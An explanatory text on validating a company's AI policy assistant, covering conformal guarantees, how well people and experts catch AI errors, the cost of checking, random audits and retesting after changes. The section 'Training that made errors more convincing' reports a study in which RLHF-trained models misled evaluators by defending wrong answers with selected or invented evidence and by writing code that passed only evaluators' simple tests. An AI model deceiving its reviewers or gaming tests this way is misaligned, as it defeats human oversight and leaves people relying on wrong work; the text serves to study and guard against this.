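### What a conformal guarantee covers

A threshold that worked on 200 labelled answers may work less well on the next 10,000. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for choosing a threshold with a guarantee.

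Suppose a company's program has to decide which of ten policies a question is about, and gives each policy a score for how badly it fits. The company takes 99 questions whose right policy it knows, sorts the scores of those right policies from lowest to highest, and uses the 90th as a cut-off. For a new question, the program lists every policy that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the new question is of the same kind as the 99, the list includes the right policy with a probability of at least 90%, because that policy's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, and 90 of those places are at or below the cut-off. The list tends to be longer when the question is less clear.

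This method, called split conformal prediction, doesn't transfer directly to written answers, because a program can't list every correct wording. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes abstention as a promising alternative. One approach, conformal risk control, limits the share of all questions for which the system gives an answer and that answer is wrong. With n labelled answers, the company chooses the most generous threshold for which

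(accepted wrong answers + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

is no higher than the limit. Suppose the limit is 5%. Accepting only the assistant's top group gives (6 + 1) ÷ 201 = 3.5%, which is within the limit. Adding the second group gives (15 + 1) ÷ 201 = 8.0%, which is not. So the company would again accept only the top group.

The guarantee limits accepted errors as a share of all questions, so the error rate among accepted answers can be higher than the limit. A limit of 5% allows 500 accepted errors in 10,000 questions, and if the assistant answers only 6,000 of them, 500 errors would be 8.3% of the answers that staff receive. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* sets out to control the error rate among accepted answers, which is the rate an employee wants to know. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so it could hold for the company as a whole even if a third of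 accepted pension answers were wrong.

A conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new questions and the labelled ones are so alike that shuffling them together would make no difference. Labels taken from complaints break this assumption, as does a new pension scheme that changes what people ask about. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its acceptance thresholds on separate labelled data, much as a conformal method would, but doesn't claim a conformal guarantee, partly because the questions may change.

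Conformal methods can also remove doubtful claims from a long answer, so that the remaining claims are all correct with a chosen probability. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a claim counts as correct if its support from a reference text scores above a fixed level, and a language model may supply that score. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the scores are. Removing a claim can also make an answer misleading, even if every remaining sentence is true. For example, an answer about parental leave could mislead a new employee if the filter deletes "first-year staff get less".

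### How well readers catch errors

Sending an answer to a person helps only if the person notices what is wrong with it. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated chatbots' accuracy and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, though most of the 301 participants lacked expertise in the subjects. The area under the ROC curve for their estimates was about 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities on the same kind of questions.

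People did trust an explanation less when it opened with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, however, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. An employee who sees a warning on the policy assistant's answer therefore needs another source to consult, such as the policy itself or a reviewer.

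Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied a similar problem, which they call "cognitive surrender". The 359 participants in their experiment followed the chatbot's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. As verifiers, they had a true positive rate of 92.7% and a true negative rate of 20.2%. If the policy assistant's readers were like them, they would accept 8,343 right answers and 798 wrong ones, which would raise accuracy from 90% to 91.3%. Wharton Executive Education (2026) adds that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even though it was wrong about half the time.

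Incentives and feedback help somewhat. In a third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Staff who use the policy assistant rarely get such feedback and may not learn of an error until finance rejects a claim.

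The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another 2026 experiment, which deliberately used a model that was usually wrong so that relying on it could not be sensible. Without AI, people said they didn't know in 44% of responses and were correct in 27%. With AI, these figures fell to 3% and 9%, and paying people for accuracy raised them only to 8% and 16%. A tool that always gives an answer may therefore make its users less likely to admit that they don't know.

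### Experts and automated advice

Expertise protects reviewers, but not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

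| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test that used only correct suggestions would not have shown the benefit of experience. The system was simulated and its error rate was high, so we can't use the figures to predict how often radiologists err in practice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that radiologists with more training were much less likely to follow wrong advice, but it was a smaller study, with only about 20 participants.

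Experts may notice a problem and still not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after altering some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. Yet they seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the system's, whether the system was right or wrong.

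People can also defer to a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it must have ignored much of its good advice.

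Results were more encouraging in a randomised trial of an AI system for complex heart disease. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, but according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists overseeing the system identified most hallucinations and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. These doctors were working on cases in their own field. Checking is harder when reviewers cannot get the evidence, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical review, notes that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify.

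The company's reviewers should have the relevant policy open, and for topics where errors are expensive, they could write down the rule before they see the assistant's answer. The company should also test its reviewers, as it tests its judge, by slipping in answers it knows are wrong. Real errors from the labelled sample are better for this than invented ones.

### Training that made errors more convincing

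An early experiment suggested that training a model could make reviewers' work harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested each of two small models, now very old, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people are likely to approve. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

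For the passages, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests. After the training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more accurate. With one reward, they approved 65.1% of the wrong answers about passages, up from 41.0%. With another, they approved 70.2%, up from 46.7%. The share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 points.

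The question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programs had become harder to read and passed the simple tests that the student evaluators tended to write. It is unsurprising that they passed, because the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and the training had rewarded passing the two simplest tests.

The time limits matter a great deal because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes. Evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument, which the training had improved. A policy reviewer with the right section open is in a better position, but if the company gives each reviewer less time to clear a backlog, the conditions start to resemble those of the experiment.

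### When checking saves time

Using an assistant and checking its work is worthwhile only if it takes less time than doing the work unaided. Let u be the time the task takes without the assistant, c the time it takes to check an answer, and q the share of answers that someone has to redo. If redoing an answer takes as long as starting from scratch, checking saves time when

c + q × u < u

Checking every policy answer saves no time, because checking an answer takes five minutes, as long as looking it up. If quoting the rule cut the check to two minutes, and one answer in ten still had to be looked up, the average would be 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 minutes, half the time. For a market report that takes eight hours to write and three to check, using the assistant saves time if 40% of its reports need rewriting (3 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2 hours) but wastes it if 70% do (3 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6 hours).

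The formula assumes that the check finds every error. If it misses some, the comparison should also include the loss they cause. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) set up such a case with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing nine figures from company accounts. Each look-up took 3 minutes, and an uncaught error meant a loss of 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes and loses less time than checking none if more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

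A partial check can be better still. The reviewer caught 32% of the defective drafts with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. One look-up takes 3 minutes and saves an average of 0.32 × 600 = 192 minutes per defective draft, so it saves time overall when more than 1.6% of drafts are defective. Going from one look-up to nine takes 24 more minutes and catches the other 68%, which saves time overall only when more than 5.9% are defective. A single look-up is the best choice between those two rates. The first minutes of a check are often the most productive, though the percentages here are rough because there were only 25 defective drafts at each level.

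The company can save more by choosing which answers to check. Its judge refers 1,500 of the 10,000 answers to reviewers, including 600 of the 1,000 wrong ones. Since the judge names the failed criterion and quotes the policy, suppose each review takes four minutes. The reviews then take 100 hours and can catch up to 600 errors, or one every ten minutes. The other 400 wrong answers reach staff without review. If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors they see, they correct 480, and a total of 520 wrong answers reach staff.

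If the company instead used confidence to choose which answers to review, it would review 4,000 answers and could catch 700 errors. At five minutes per answer, this would take 333 hours. That is 233 hours more than reviewing the judge's referrals, and it would catch only 100 more errors, or one every 140 minutes. At £30 an hour, each additional error would cost £70 to find, slightly more than the £65.50 that an average error costs. It is therefore better to start with the judge's referrals. Reviewers with time left could move on to low-confidence answers on topics where errors are expensive.

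Monperrus argues in a short essay that any arrangement like this will fail, because AI produces work so much faster than people can read it that reviewers burn out and start approving everything. Monperrus therefore wants AI to do the checking as well. This is a persuasive argument against having people check every answer. But if models do all the checking, nobody will know how many errors the model that produces the answers and the model that checks them have in common. People can find out by labelling a small random sample of the answers.

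### Auditing accepted answers

A random audit is a regular check of answers the system has accepted. Without one, the company sees only the errors its judge has flagged and has no way to notice the other 400.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated food assistance payments in the United States. It compared a system in which people reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged with one that also kept ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target with the first system and 25 with the second. When it flagged all of them, the numbers rose to 21 and 27, and a gap remained because only ordinary reviews could find some types of error. The reviewers' skill mattered about as much. When they corrected only 60% of flagged errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 24.

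Suppose the policy company audits 200 of the 8,500 accepted answers each month, which takes about 17 hours. If 9 are wrong, the estimated error rate among accepted answers is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 8.3%, or about 200 to 700 errors a month. The estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about the judge.

The company should decide in advance what result would make it act. With the current error rate of 4.7%, a sample of 200 contains 16 or more errors about 3% of the time. If the rate doubled, that would happen nearly 80% of the time. Sixteen errors would therefore be a reasonable threshold for detecting a large increase, though a small increase could take several months to detect.

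Auditors should not know which answers the judge accepted. If they receive a batch labelled "accepted", they will expect the answers to be correct and may read less closely. Mixing the accepted answers being audited with answers the judge referred to a person avoids this, and it keeps errors common enough to hold the auditors' attention.

An audit can find no errors of a certain kind even when the model sometimes makes them. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* used a language model to classify research abstracts about Alzheimer's treatments, and experts checked a random sample of 50. They agreed with the model on 82%. In the rest, the model labeled weak evidence neutral where the experts considered it positive. It never invented support for a treatment in this sample, but with only 50 abstracts checked, the true rate of invented support could still be as high as about 6%.

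### Testing again after a change

Audits find problems after staff have received the answers. When the company knows that something is about to change, it can test first.

Before an upgrade, the company can run the new assistant on the 200 labelled questions and compare its answers with the old ones. If 160 of them mean the same as before and the policies haven't changed, their labels still apply, and the markers need to read only the other 40. This finds new errors quickly, but the company may have adjusted its prompt to suit those questions. It still needs a random sample of new answers to set the threshold and to measure the judge's error rates again. Until it has that sample, it can send more answers to reviewers. If the assistant's developer updates the model without notice, the company should ask for a fixed version.

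A change in the questions is easier to miss. Moon recalibrated small models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set. This worked worse than telling the models they could abstain, even though both sets consisted of short factual questions. The company can track how many questions fall under each topic and each confidence group, since a sudden shift suggests that the old accuracy figures no longer apply, although they could also stop applying without any shift.

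When a policy changes, some of the company's reference answers become wrong. The company should therefore label each one with the policy section it came from and the date. If the travel policy changes on 1 April, the company can then find and correct every reference answer that depends on it, and send all travel questions to a person for a while.

The number of new travel answers the markers should read depends on the threshold. If they find no errors in 30 answers, the error rate is probably below 10%, so 30 is about the minimum for a threshold of 90%. But an assistant that is right 95% of the time has only a 21% chance of getting 30 answers right in a row, so the markers will usually have to read more.
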